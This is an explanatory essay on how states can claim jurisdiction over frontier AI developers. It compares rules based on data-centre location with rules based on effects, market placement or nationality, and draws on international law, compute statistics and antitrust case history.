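# Regulating frontier AI by where the computers are or by where the effects are felt

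## What it takes for a state to regulate an AI company abroad

Jurisdiction over AI concerns which states may make rules for an AI developer and which can enforce them. Every rule needs a hook, a fact that ties a person or an event to a state's law. The hook can be the location of a data centre, the place where somebody suffers harm, the market in which a company sells, or the nationality of the people involved. The main choice for a state that wants to govern advanced AI is between regulating the data centres on its own soil and regulating anyone whose AI causes effects there, wherever they built it.

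### One model, six states

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. AI models are harder to tie to one country than factories are, because each stage of a model's life can happen in a different place. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, using enormous amounts of data. For a large model, this occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, usually in one data centre or a few. The trained weights are stored as a file, so anyone who holds them can copy them to a computer in another country, and the copy works as well as the original. Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and it happens in whatever data centre answers the user's request.

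Single-purpose systems cause less of this trouble. Developers typically build them on their own data, with infrastructure inside one jurisdiction, whereas general-purpose models cross borders easily, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025). In the paper's example, a developer trains a model on the personal data of EU residents, probably breaking the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An unconnected person later fine-tunes that model (trains it a little further) for some local purpose. The paper raises the question of what a European regulator should do about that person.

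Large compute providers spread their data centres over many countries to reduce delays and withstand local failures, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). A developer can still control where its model runs. OpenAI and Google already offer settings that keep inference inside a chosen region, and *Beyond Training* (2026) rates these settings as ready to use today, so the state that hosts inference has often been chosen deliberately.

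Suppose a company incorporated in state A trains a frontier model in state B, in a data centre owned by a cloud company from state C. After training, the developer copies the weights to servers in state D and runs inference there. A customer in state E gets the model to write malicious code and uses the code to shut down a hospital's network in state F.

All six states have some claim to regulate part of this. They differ a great deal in what they could do about it.

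### Making a rule, hearing a case, forcing compliance

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three separate powers. The usual definitions come from the Restatement of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. The Restatement binds nobody, though courts and scholars lean on it. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, sets out the definitions in the fourth edition, which dates from 2018:

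- Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make its law apply to persons, property or conduct.
- Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals.
- Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to use its power to compel compliance.

State F can prescribe by passing a statute that requires every developer to stop its models from helping with attacks on hospitals in F. Its courts can then hear a case against the developer and fine it. But the developer doesn't appear in court and has no office, bank account or servers in F, so F has nothing within its borders from which to collect the fine. F's officials can't inspect the data centre in B or freeze the company's accounts in A unless that state agrees.

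The rule that keeps F's officials from enforcing its laws abroad goes back to the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French ship had collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted a Frenchman for it. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to acts abroad, but may not exercise their power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, counts arrests, the seizure of evidence and the inspection of facilities as exercises of that power. The French ship had sailed on to Istanbul, as the UN's International Law Commission notes in an annex on extraterritorial jurisdiction, ILC (2006), so Turkey could hold its trial. A developer that serves its model from state D does not have to enter F's territory, where F could enforce its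 laws against it.

One way around the border is for state C to order its own cloud company to hand over records stored in B, which C can do without sending anyone there. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 because it had run into trouble getting data that American providers stored abroad. Whether international law allows such orders is unsettled, and Ryngaert thinks much will depend on how narrowly states draw them and what safeguards they include. C's power over the company also doesn't give it control of the building. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), which reviews 775 data centres outside the United States, cautions that a government claiming jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily gain control of the equipment or the data.

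A state's law can also reach a company abroad through private lawsuits, because courts in civil cases may apply a foreign state's law. The Hague Court of Appeal did so in 2021, when it ruled under Nigerian law on Shell's liability for an oil leak in Nigeria. Similarly, the hospital in F could sue the developer in A, where judges might decide the case by F's law and bailiffs could enforce the judgment. F's regulator would struggle to do the same, because courts rarely apply another state's criminal, administrative or tax law, according to Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*. A rule based on effects is therefore more likely to be enforced in A if it creates a right to damages than if it creates a fine, assuming A's courts will take the case.

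The UK's dealings with Clearview AI show how long it can take to establish that a regulator has authority over a foreign company. Clearview, a US company, collected pictures of faces from the open internet and sold police and security agencies a tool for searching them. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Clearview argued, among other things, that the law did not cover its services to foreign governments. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal rejected this argument in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) and sent the case back to a lower tribunal to decide the substance. More than three years after the fine, the courts had settled only that the regulator had the authority to impose it, and in December 2025 the Upper Tribunal allowed Clearview to challenge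 that ruling in the Court of Appeal.

### The grounds international law recognises

A state also needs a legal basis for making a law that reaches abroad. Under a literal reading of *Lotus*, states may legislate for the whole world except where some rule forbids it. In practice, states are more cautious and normally cite one of a short list of accepted grounds. In the 2018 Restatement, these grounds rest on a general requirement of a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates.

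**Territory** is the least disputed ground for jurisdiction, but there is no settled rule on how weak the territorial link may be. In 2013 a New York court found territorial jurisdiction in a foreign bribery case because emails had passed through a server in the United States. Ryngaert finds such links troubling because the people involved could hardly have foreseen which law would apply. A training run that fills a data centre in B for three months is plainly conduct in B. A single request that a cloud company happens to route through D for a second or two looks more like the emails in the New York case.

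Serious disputes begin with jurisdiction based on **effects**. The 2018 Restatement's section on effects, reprinted on the page for *Chua Han Mow v. United States* in an open H2O casebook, accepts jurisdiction over conduct that has a "substantial effect" within the state. US courts have used this ground against foreign cartels since the Alcoa judgment of 1945. The effects in *Lotus* were physical, but Oxman writes that most of the controversy since then has been about economic effects, because economic activity in one state may have effects in many. He says the same of speech and information. AI can have both physical and less tangible effects. A disabled hospital network resembles a collision at sea, while a chatbot that shifts political opinion in forty countries is the kind of case that worries critics. *Lotus* also left open how to treat people who could not have known that their acts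 would cause harm in a particular foreign state, which may well describe the developer in A.

Timing is another difficulty. The older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, from 1987, covers conduct abroad that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect. Read literally, neither edition covers a model that could help somebody attack F but has not yet done so, if its developers mean no harm. Yet regulation of dangerous AI would be most useful before the harm occurs.

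**Nationality** lets a state govern its own people and companies wherever they act. Section 410 of the 2018 Restatement, reprinted in H2O's *United States v. Walczak*, lists no exceptions to this rule, and other states largely accept it. A company's nationality can be hard to determine. Many common-law countries use the place of incorporation, many civil-law countries use the company's seat, and for some purposes a state may claim a company because its nationals control it. The United States has drawn protests by applying sanctions law to foreign subsidiaries on the basis of such control.

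**Protection of the state** covers acts abroad that threaten a state's security or core functions. Section 412, as reproduced in H2O's *United States v. Campbell*, lists espionage, certain acts of terrorism and counterfeiting among its examples. This ground requires no effect on the territory, so it could fill the gap in timing. F could declare that a model with certain abilities threatens its security before anyone has misused it. It is unclear how far this ground extends. International law leaves each state to define its own security. Ryngaert's example is Hong Kong's national security law of 2020, which on its face reaches foreigners abroad who criticise Chinese policy there. A state that used this ground freely against AI companies should expect other states to do the same.

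**Universality** requires no connection to the state, but it applies only to a few offences, such as piracy, genocide and torture, and building a dangerous model is not one of them.

(Some states also claim jurisdiction because a victim is their national. That is probably the most controversial ground of all, and states seldom use it outside criminal law.)

In criminal cases, the ILC found that effects and protection were more controversial grounds for jurisdiction than territory or nationality, though less so than before. In commercial matters, it found that states relied mainly on nationality and effects. The grounds have no formal ranking, so A, B and F can all be right at once.

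### How much computation, and where

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. It differs from a compute-location hook, which makes a rule apply because the computers are in the state's territory. The threshold is a proxy for capability, since models trained with more computation tend to be able to do more. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes another, which would rise over time so that it only ever covered a small number of frontier systems.

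If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the developer's model took 3 × 10²⁶ to train, the model is over the threshold whether the training happened in B, in F or half in each. But a threshold alone gives F no authority over anyone. F also needs a basis for jurisdiction, which could be that a model over the threshold is trained in F, is sold in F or causes damage in F. A rule in B that covered all training there, with no threshold, would apply to a student's toy model as well as the frontier one. Laws often combine a threshold with a basis for jurisdiction, and a law that mentions computation may apply regardless of where the computers are.

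### Four hooks

Applied to the example, the hooks give power to different states.

| Hook | The rule applies because | States in the example | What they can reach without foreign help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-location | the computers that train or run the model stand in the territory | B (training), D (inference) | the building, the chips, the power supply, any weights stored there |
| Effects | conduct abroad has, or is meant to have, substantial effects in the territory | F | whatever the developer happens to own or do in F |
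| Market-placement | a company offers the model or service in the state's market | E, and F if the developer sells there too | sales, payments and access in that market |
| Person-based | of the nationality or identity of the developer, cloud operator or user | A (developer), C (cloud company), E if the user is its national | the company's registration, managers and accounts at home; the user in person |

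Market-placement and effects are easy to confuse because a company that sells in a country usually has effects there. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws depend on where users are, regardless of where the company is registered, and one of them covers systems "publicly accessible in California" with over a million monthly users. This is market-placement, since a developer can foresee the obligation and can leave the market. In the example, the developer may never have sold anything in F, in which case F can base its claim to regulate only on the harm. The Clearview case is closer to effects, because the tribunal was considering services to foreign clients and the link to Britain was the people in the pictures.

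The table may need a seventh state, the home state of the company that supplied the data centre's chips. *Beyond Training* credits Hawkins and colleagues with distinguishing between a data centre's territory, its cloud provider's nationality and its chip supplier's nationality. The chip supplier's home state can't tell the user in E what to do, but it may be able to decide whether the data centre in B gets built.

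Which approach a state should prefer depends on two things, which may favor different approaches. The first is how well a rule constrains dangerous capabilities, those that could cause large-scale harm, such as expert help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Good evidence would be a developer that delayed a training run, held back a release or guarded its model weights better before any harm occurred, and that couldn't easily have avoided doing so by moving its computers or leaving a market. A fine after a catastrophe counts only to the extent that fear of being fined changed the developer's behavior beforehand.

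The other is whether the rule survives conflict with other states. It survives only if the regulating state keeps applying it, and foreign companies keep obeying it, after another government protests, forbids its companies to comply or orders them to do the opposite. The best available evidence comes from past disputes over antitrust, securities and data, and from the first disputes over AI.

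## Regulating where the computers are

A state that adopts a compute-location hook regulates the data centres on its own soil and, through them, the companies that use them. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large cluster of chips.
2. Such clusters are few and easy to find.
3. The state where a cluster stands can inspect it and cut it off.
4. It can do this before the model has harmed anybody.

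If these hold, state B in the earlier example could stop a dangerous model during training, while state F could act only after the attack on its hospital. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind and say small states have it as well as large ones. They think compute could give some power over AI to states that have neither leading developers, like those in the United States, nor a market that developers can't give up, like the European Union's.

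### How big the clusters are

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company filings. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026 and had cost about $36 billion. Its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second, behind Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, and ahead of OpenAI's at Abilene, Texas. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August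 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

China's sites are much smaller. Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has roughly 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Cottier and Bye (2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts.

Bigger clusters also finish sooner, which matters for a regulator that hopes to intervene. Colossus 2 has a peak speed of 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second in eight-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format. Suppose a developer gets 40% of that in practice (an assumption, though not a wild one). The model in the earlier example, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, would then need

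3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 2.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 340,000 seconds,

or about four days. Horinger, with a peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰, would need 54 days on the same assumption.

So a host state that wanted to interrupt this run at Colossus 2 would have to notice it within days. Horinger can't compete with the largest American sites, but it could still take a model past a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks. A regulator that enforces a fixed threshold therefore has to monitor more than the few largest sites, and the number of sites it has to watch grows as chips improve.

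### Which countries have them

Customs records give the best recent picture of where AI compute is. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves under a fifth for all other countries. An earlier Epoch AI count of known clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. That count covered perhaps 10 to 20% of global capacity, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as a lower bound.

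In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed the cloud regions of six large providers, three American and three Chinese. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres that customers can choose by location. Of the 187 regions, 101 offered GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI work.

| What the researchers counted | United States | China | All others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
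| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Public cloud regions with GPUs, October 2023 | 22 | 27 | 52 | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |

China leads in the last row because each region counts once, however many chips it holds. Cloud companies keep those numbers secret. The census also left out Google's own AI chips and the private clusters of companies such as Meta, so it is a poor guide to how much compute a country has. It is a better guide to which countries have any. Seventeen countries offered chips good enough for training: the United States, China and fifteen others that make up the paper's "Compute North". Thirteen had only older chips, better suited to inference, and make up its "Compute South". The rest of the world had no public cloud GPUs.

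ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a later census that found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of them equipped for training. Some of that growth may come from counting more providers, since the later census included European ones such as OVHcloud. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) similarly counts 32 countries with compute for advanced AI and more than 150 with none.

Regulating by where the computers are is useless to those 150 at present. It is very powerful for the United States, and if Washington chose not to use it, all other states together could reach only about 28% of the compute delivered since 2022. Host states may also be reluctant to switch off data centres they have worked hard to attract. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* points out that India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI plan both treat domestic data centres as a matter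 of national interest or sovereignty.

### What can be seen from outside

Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that frontier-scale data centres use too much power and land to hide. Epoch AI's work on Horinger supports this. Its analysts judged that one building was operating because a satellite image showed cars parked out front and coloured traces left by the moving fans on its cooling towers. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI is a research group with no legal power to demand anything, whereas a host government also has planning files and electricity records and can send an inspector.

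Individual chips are harder to track than buildings. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Foreign governments that rely on a host state to declare its clusters may therefore not learn of all its compute.

A cluster's location also doesn't show what it is being used for. Anthropic, SpaceX and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and satellite images can't show which of them is training a model on a given day. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many clusters are open to remote customers, so their location doesn't show who uses them. The host state needs the operator's records to find out.

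### From registration to a halt order

The idea of governing AI through those records comes largely from *Governing Through the Cloud*. Its authors, Lennart Heim and colleagues, want cloud companies to do for AI roughly what banks do against money laundering, which is to keep records, check who their customers are and refuse service when the law requires it. Their design puts these duties on the cloud company as a legal entity and pays less attention to where its buildings are. B could turn it into a compute-location rule by imposing the duties on every data centre in its territory. In the running example, that might work like this:

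1. The cloud company from C registers its cluster with B's regulator and lists the chips and the power supply. Norway already makes data centre operators register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues.
2. The developer from A asks to rent a large part of the cluster. The cloud company checks who the developer is and who controls it.
3. During training, the cloud company records how much computation the job has used. As the total approaches 10²⁶ operations, it notifies the regulator.
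4. If the developer has no licence, or has failed a test that B requires, the regulator orders the cloud company to cut off access. Should the company refuse, B can send officials into the building or tell the grid operator to disconnect it.

Most of this needs little new technology. Cloud companies already hold billing data and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think companies could use this data to tell a large training run from inference and to estimate how much computation the run has used. They couldn't use it to learn what data the model is trained on or whether the developer has run a particular safety test. For that, they would need access to the customer's code and data, or "confidential computing" services that let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else. Those services still have to be developed.

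B would therefore know that somebody was training a very large model, but not whether the model was learning to write malicious code. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that host states could require an audit of algorithms and data before training starts. An early audit can check the developer's security and plans, but there is no model to test yet. To catch a dangerous capability as it emerges, B would have to require tests during the run, hours apart if the run lasts four days, and have the power to stop training between them.

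Concentrated ownership makes record-keeping easier because a few companies would do most of the reporting. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. But several of them train frontier models themselves or have close partners who do, so they would be reporting on their own projects. Heim and colleagues therefore want the duties to cover internal use. A regulator would still need its own inspectors to check the figures, and Heim and colleagues say that existing governance approaches, including the EU's AI Act, have no practical arrangements for spot checks.

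The United States once planned to build part of this system. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, called for American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to tell the government when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to do this in January 2024. The rule was partly person-based, since it applied to American providers and their foreign resellers. It did not cover domestic customers, whom Heim and colleagues wanted to add. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This didn't formally end the proposal, because the duty to identify customers also rested on a January 2021 order about malicious cyber activity, but the department does not appear to have finalized the rule. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats a customer-identification scheme as something the United States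 still needs.

### Keeping inference inside a border

After training, a model may run for years, and some of its abilities depend on how much computation it gets while running. In an illustration from *Beyond Training*, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that tries many answers or reasons at length. If that is even roughly right, the states that host the computers running models matter more than training thresholds suggest.

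The region settings from OpenAI and Google are a form of jurisdiction-bounded inference, in which a model runs only on computers inside a chosen territory. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates them "ready to use", which means only that a major provider has the underlying technology in service, not that a regulator can rely on them. The readiness ratings for all twenty of the paper's inference-stage controls hold only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

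A hospital in E that selects its own country and trusts its provider can expect the provider to process its requests there. E's regulator has much less assurance, because it mostly has to take the provider's word for where a request went and which model answered it. The setting also doesn't restrict access to copies of the same model in D, which anyone in E might reach by choosing another region or provider.

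A foreign provider that processes data locally must still obey the law of its home state, so local processing does not remove foreign influence over it. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that they can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

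Models that people can download are another gap. Gomes (2026) observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that compute-based rules work well for assigning obligations to developers of the most advanced models, but less well for smaller models that run on consumer hardware. A state could in principle regulate a laptop in its territory just as it regulates a data centre, but the laptop is harder to find.

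### Training in one state, inference in another

In the running example, the developer trains in B and serves users from D. B's power over the model is greatest before the developer copies the weights out of the country. After that, B can erase the copy in its own data centre and punish the developer through any assets it still has in B, but the copy in D keeps running. So if B cares about what the model does later, it has to attach conditions to the training run, such as requiring the developer to pass certain tests before moving the weights.

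D, by contrast, had no say in how the developer trained the model and can only decide whether to let it run there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues see this gatekeeping as the main power of the Compute South. How much leverage it gives D depends on the product. A voice assistant works badly if the server is far from the user, so the developer has a reason to serve nearby users from D and accept its rules. A coding agent that works alone for six hours can run almost anywhere, which gives D less leverage over its developer.

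Territorial rules at the two stages can complement each other. B might require safety tests and issue a certificate, and D might refuse to host any model that lacks one. This works only if D trusts B's tests and the file that arrives in D is the model B tested. D's regulator could check the file against a digital fingerprint in B's certificate, though any later fine-tuning would change the fingerprint.

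### One training run in several states

Developers have begun to split single training runs across multiple sites, partly because local power grids can't supply enough electricity. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres. One of Google's clusters includes campuses in Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so they can work on the same job.

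Much larger networks look possible. Rahman describes a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI in which Sevilla and Troynikov found that developers could train one model across many large data centres. Their example had 23 sites, 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and a total draw of 10 gigawatts, about ten times that of Colossus 2. Developers also have an incentive to build such networks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Colossus 2 had in August 2026. Spreading a run over many small sites is less efficient than using one large site, and the loss grows with the number of sites.

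In the United States, one federal government has authority over all the sites in such a network, but a network of that length in Europe could cross half a dozen national borders.

Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations equally between B and F, and both states have a threshold of 10²⁶. If each state counts only the computation on its own soil, each counts 8 × 10²⁵ operations and neither rule applies. The obvious fix is for both to count the whole run. B would then be considering the amount of computation in F when deciding whether its law covers a data centre in B, which is a much smaller claim of authority than regulating the data centre in F. But B's regulator would need to learn about the other half, either from the developer or from its counterpart in F.

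Whether B can stop the run depends on how often the sites have to exchange results. If they must do so after every step, B can halt everything by disconnecting its half, at least until the developer reorganises the job. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer, and Rahman mentions one from Google researchers that tolerates partial hardware failures. With a method like that, B would control only its own share of the run. The site in F could carry on at half speed without B, and would probably have its own up-to-date copy of the weights.

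Even a single site can span two jurisdictions. The chips for Colossus 2 are in Tennessee, but SpaceX placed gas turbines for it just over the border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, so Tennessee does not have jurisdiction over all of the power plant. A law on "clusters" would also need a tighter definition than Epoch AI's, which counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them.

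### When the host agrees to apply foreign law

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host state has agreed to give up some of its territorial powers in favour of another state. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such arrangement in 2017. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg data centre. The premises are still Luxembourg territory, but under the treaty Luxembourg's officials may not enter them without Estonia's consent.

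Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025, would extend the idea to commercial computing. It has three types of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use under an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In an extended hub, an operator would run the data centre under the foreign state's law. In a virtual hub, a cloud company would serve ordinary customers, and their content would come under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia had approved. Saudi courts would help enforce that state's court orders.

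If B signed an agreement like this with A, the location of the computers would no longer determine which state's AI law applied. Model weights are data, so a model trained in such a hub might have to satisfy A's AI rules and none of B's. If A had no AI rules, the model might not be subject to any. A would gain the right to make rules for the hub and perhaps some right to inspect it. In an emergency, though, the police outside the hub and the grid powering it would still be B's. A's authority would last only as long as B honoured the agreement, which makes it weaker than the territorial jurisdiction it would replace.

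Such agreements could also help with safety. A small state that hosts a large cluster may lack people who can evaluate a frontier model, and it could invite a better-equipped state to apply its own rules to the cluster.

### Data centres in orbit

In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, and Google and SpaceX have announced plans for computing in space. No state has territory in orbit, but under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that has registered a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. An orbital data centre would therefore be subject to the law of the state that registered it, whichever countries it passed over, much as a ship on the high seas is subject to the law of its flag state.

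Only a launching state may register an object, but that term covers any state that launches the object, pays for the launch, or has territory or facilities that the launch uses. When several states qualify, they agree among themselves which one will register it. A company might therefore have some influence over which law applies through its choice of launch site and partners.

The state of registry has clear authority to make rules, but it can't send an inspector up to the satellite or have a grid operator cut the power, which comes from solar panels. It can act only on the ground, through the company's offices, its launch licences and the stations that send commands to the satellite, if these are on its territory. The treaty also requires states to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space, so a state could make AI rules a condition of the licence. It would then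 be regulating the operator more than the place where the computers are.

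## How antitrust law came to follow effects

A foreign AI system can do damage in a country that has no large data centres. To regulate the developer, that country must base its jurisdiction on the effects felt there. Judges worked out most of the law on this kind of jurisdiction in cases under antitrust law, which forbids cartels and the abuse of monopoly power. The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade among the states or with foreign nations. Congress left it unclear whether the ban covered agreements companies made abroad, and American courts have changed their answer considerably since.

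### The place of the act

Antitrust law began with a territorial rule. American Banana, an Alabama company, was building a plantation and a railway in Panama near the Costa Rican border. United Fruit, the New Jersey company that dominated the trade, demanded that American Banana join a scheme to monopolise bananas. American Banana refused, and United Fruit allegedly got Costa Rican soldiers to seize the plantation, according to PastPaperHero's *Am. Banana Co. v. United Fruit Co*, a summary for law students. American Banana sued under the Sherman Act and lost.

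In the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Banana Company v. United Fruit Company* (1909), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes began with the general rule that the law of the country where an act is done determines whether it is lawful. The rule had an exception for places without a sovereign, such as the high seas, but Panama and Costa Rica, where the disputed acts took place, both had one. The rule applied even though both companies were American.

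Applied to AI, Holmes's rule would work much like regulating by where the computers are. The states where a developer trained and ran its model would decide what was lawful, and the state whose hospital was disabled would have no say.

### Intent and effect

The rule had weakened by 1945, when the government's case against the aluminium company Alcoa reached its final appeal. The Supreme Court lacked a quorum, so the case went to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, where Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion. Most of the opinion is about Alcoa's monopoly in the United States, but the part relevant here is about Aluminium Limited, a Canadian company that had taken over Alcoa's foreign properties.

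In 1931 Limited and producers from France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain set up a Swiss company called the Alliance, which gave each of them a production quota. They soon agreed that shipments to the United States would not count toward the quotas. From 1936, a member that exceeded its quota paid the Alliance a royalty, which rose with the excess, and the Alliance shared the money among the members. The members now agreed to count shipments to the United States, so a producer that expanded to serve American customers could end up paying its rivals.

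The aluminum cartel's members had made their agreement outside the United States. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand doubted that Congress wanted to "punish all whom its courts can catch" for conduct with no consequences in the country. But he thought it settled that a state may hold foreigners liable for conduct abroad whose consequences at home it condemns. Foreign defendants in earlier cases had sent agents into the United States, but Hand didn't think this mattered, because an agent is only a means of carrying out somebody else's purpose.

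Hand then limited the rule. Almost any cut in supply in Europe or South America might have some repercussion in the United States, and punishing all of them would cause international trouble. An agreement therefore fell outside the Act if its members had not intended to affect American imports, even when it did affect them. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the Act did not cover an agreement that was intended to affect imports but had no effect on them, so the government's case needed both intent and effect.

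Intent was easy to show, since the members had deliberately changed the system in 1936, but the effect was much harder. Average yearly imports had risen from about 15 million pounds of aluminium in 1932–35 to about 33 million in the period after the new agreement. American production had risen faster, from 96 million to 262 million pounds, so imports fell from 15.6% of domestic production to 12.6%. Hand drew no conclusion from either comparison. He ruled that once the government had proved intent, Limited had to prove that the quotas had not reduced imports, partly because it had better access to the facts. Limited failed to prove this, according to conclusions of law from the later proceedings in a Department of Justice document.

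In the case that founded the effects doctrine, the court presumed an effect from the cartel's intent, without anyone having measured it. A court could rarely do the same with an AI developer, which may be careless about misuse but seldom intends it.

### The 1982 Act

Over the following decades some courts added further conditions, and from *Timberlane* in 1976 several of them weighed foreign states' interests too. Exporters had a different worry, which was that American antitrust law might punish them for arrangements that harmed only foreign customers. Congress responded with the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982. The government's lawyers Verrilli, Baer and colleagues, in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2015), reprint its text, which a court can apply in four steps:

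1. If the conduct doesn't involve trade with foreign nations, the Sherman Act applies as usual.
2. If it involves import trade, the Sherman Act also applies as usual.
3. Any other conduct in foreign trade is exempt unless it has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American domestic trade, on imports or on the business of an American exporter.
4. That effect must also give rise to a claim under the Sherman Act.

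Under the second step, the effects test applies only to companies whose products or decisions reach the United States indirectly, not to a foreign cartel that sells directly to American buyers.

American appeals courts disagree about what makes an effect "direct". The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, requires the effect to follow as an "immediate consequence" of the conduct. It took this standard from an earlier case about tomato seeds, where the supposed effect depended on innovations that might never happen. The Second and Seventh Circuits find this too strict and require only a reasonably proximate causal link, which roughly means that the harm must be close enough to the conduct for it to be fair to hold the defendant responsible. Both sides agree that conduct that "filters through many layers" and causes only "a few ripples" in the United States is too remote.

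The 1982 Act sets no dollar threshold for a "substantial" effect, and large cartels rarely contest this element. An effect is "reasonably foreseeable" if a sensible business person would have expected it. This objective test differs from the intent test in *Alcoa*. The Supreme Court still described the Sherman Act's reach in terms of intended effects in *Hartford Fire* in 1993, but the Ninth Circuit has held that the 1982 Act's wording replaces the intent requirement where the Act applies, so a defendant can be liable for effects it did not intend.

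The fourth step decides who may sue, and it has caused the most trouble.

### Buyers in Ecuador

Private plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case can recover three times their losses. This makes American courts attractive to victims of cartels everywhere, including people who bought nothing in the United States.

Appeals courts disagreed about whether foreign plaintiffs harmed abroad could sue in American courts. A Norwegian oil company sued, alleging that a conspiracy had raised the price of barge services in the North Sea. The conspiracy had also raised prices in the United States, but the Fifth Circuit dismissed the claim because the American effect had not caused the company's loss. The Second Circuit would have allowed a claim of this kind, reasoning that a worldwide scheme is harder to deter if only the American part can be punished. The Congressional Research Service's *FTAIA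 Limits Availability of U. S. Courts to Foreign Antitrust Plaintiffs* (2005) describes both decisions.

The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd v. Empagran S.A.* (2004). Vitamin manufacturers around the world had agreed to fix prices, and buyers paid more in the United States and, independently, in countries such as Ecuador. All eight participating justices agreed that a buyer in the United States could sue under the Sherman Act, but that a buyer in Ecuador could not if the claim rested only on the independent foreign harm.

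Justice Stephen Breyer gave two main reasons. One was comity, the restraint that states show out of regard for each other's laws. Applying American law to foreign conduct always risks interfering with another state's regulation. Breyer thought it reasonable to apply that law to repair harm in the United States, but saw no good justification for doing so when the harm was abroad. Even states that also ban price-fixing disagree with America about remedies, and several told the Court so. The other reason was the history of the 1982 Act, which Congress had passed to clarify the Sherman Act's reach and perhaps to limit it. Nothing suggested that Congress wanted to expand it.

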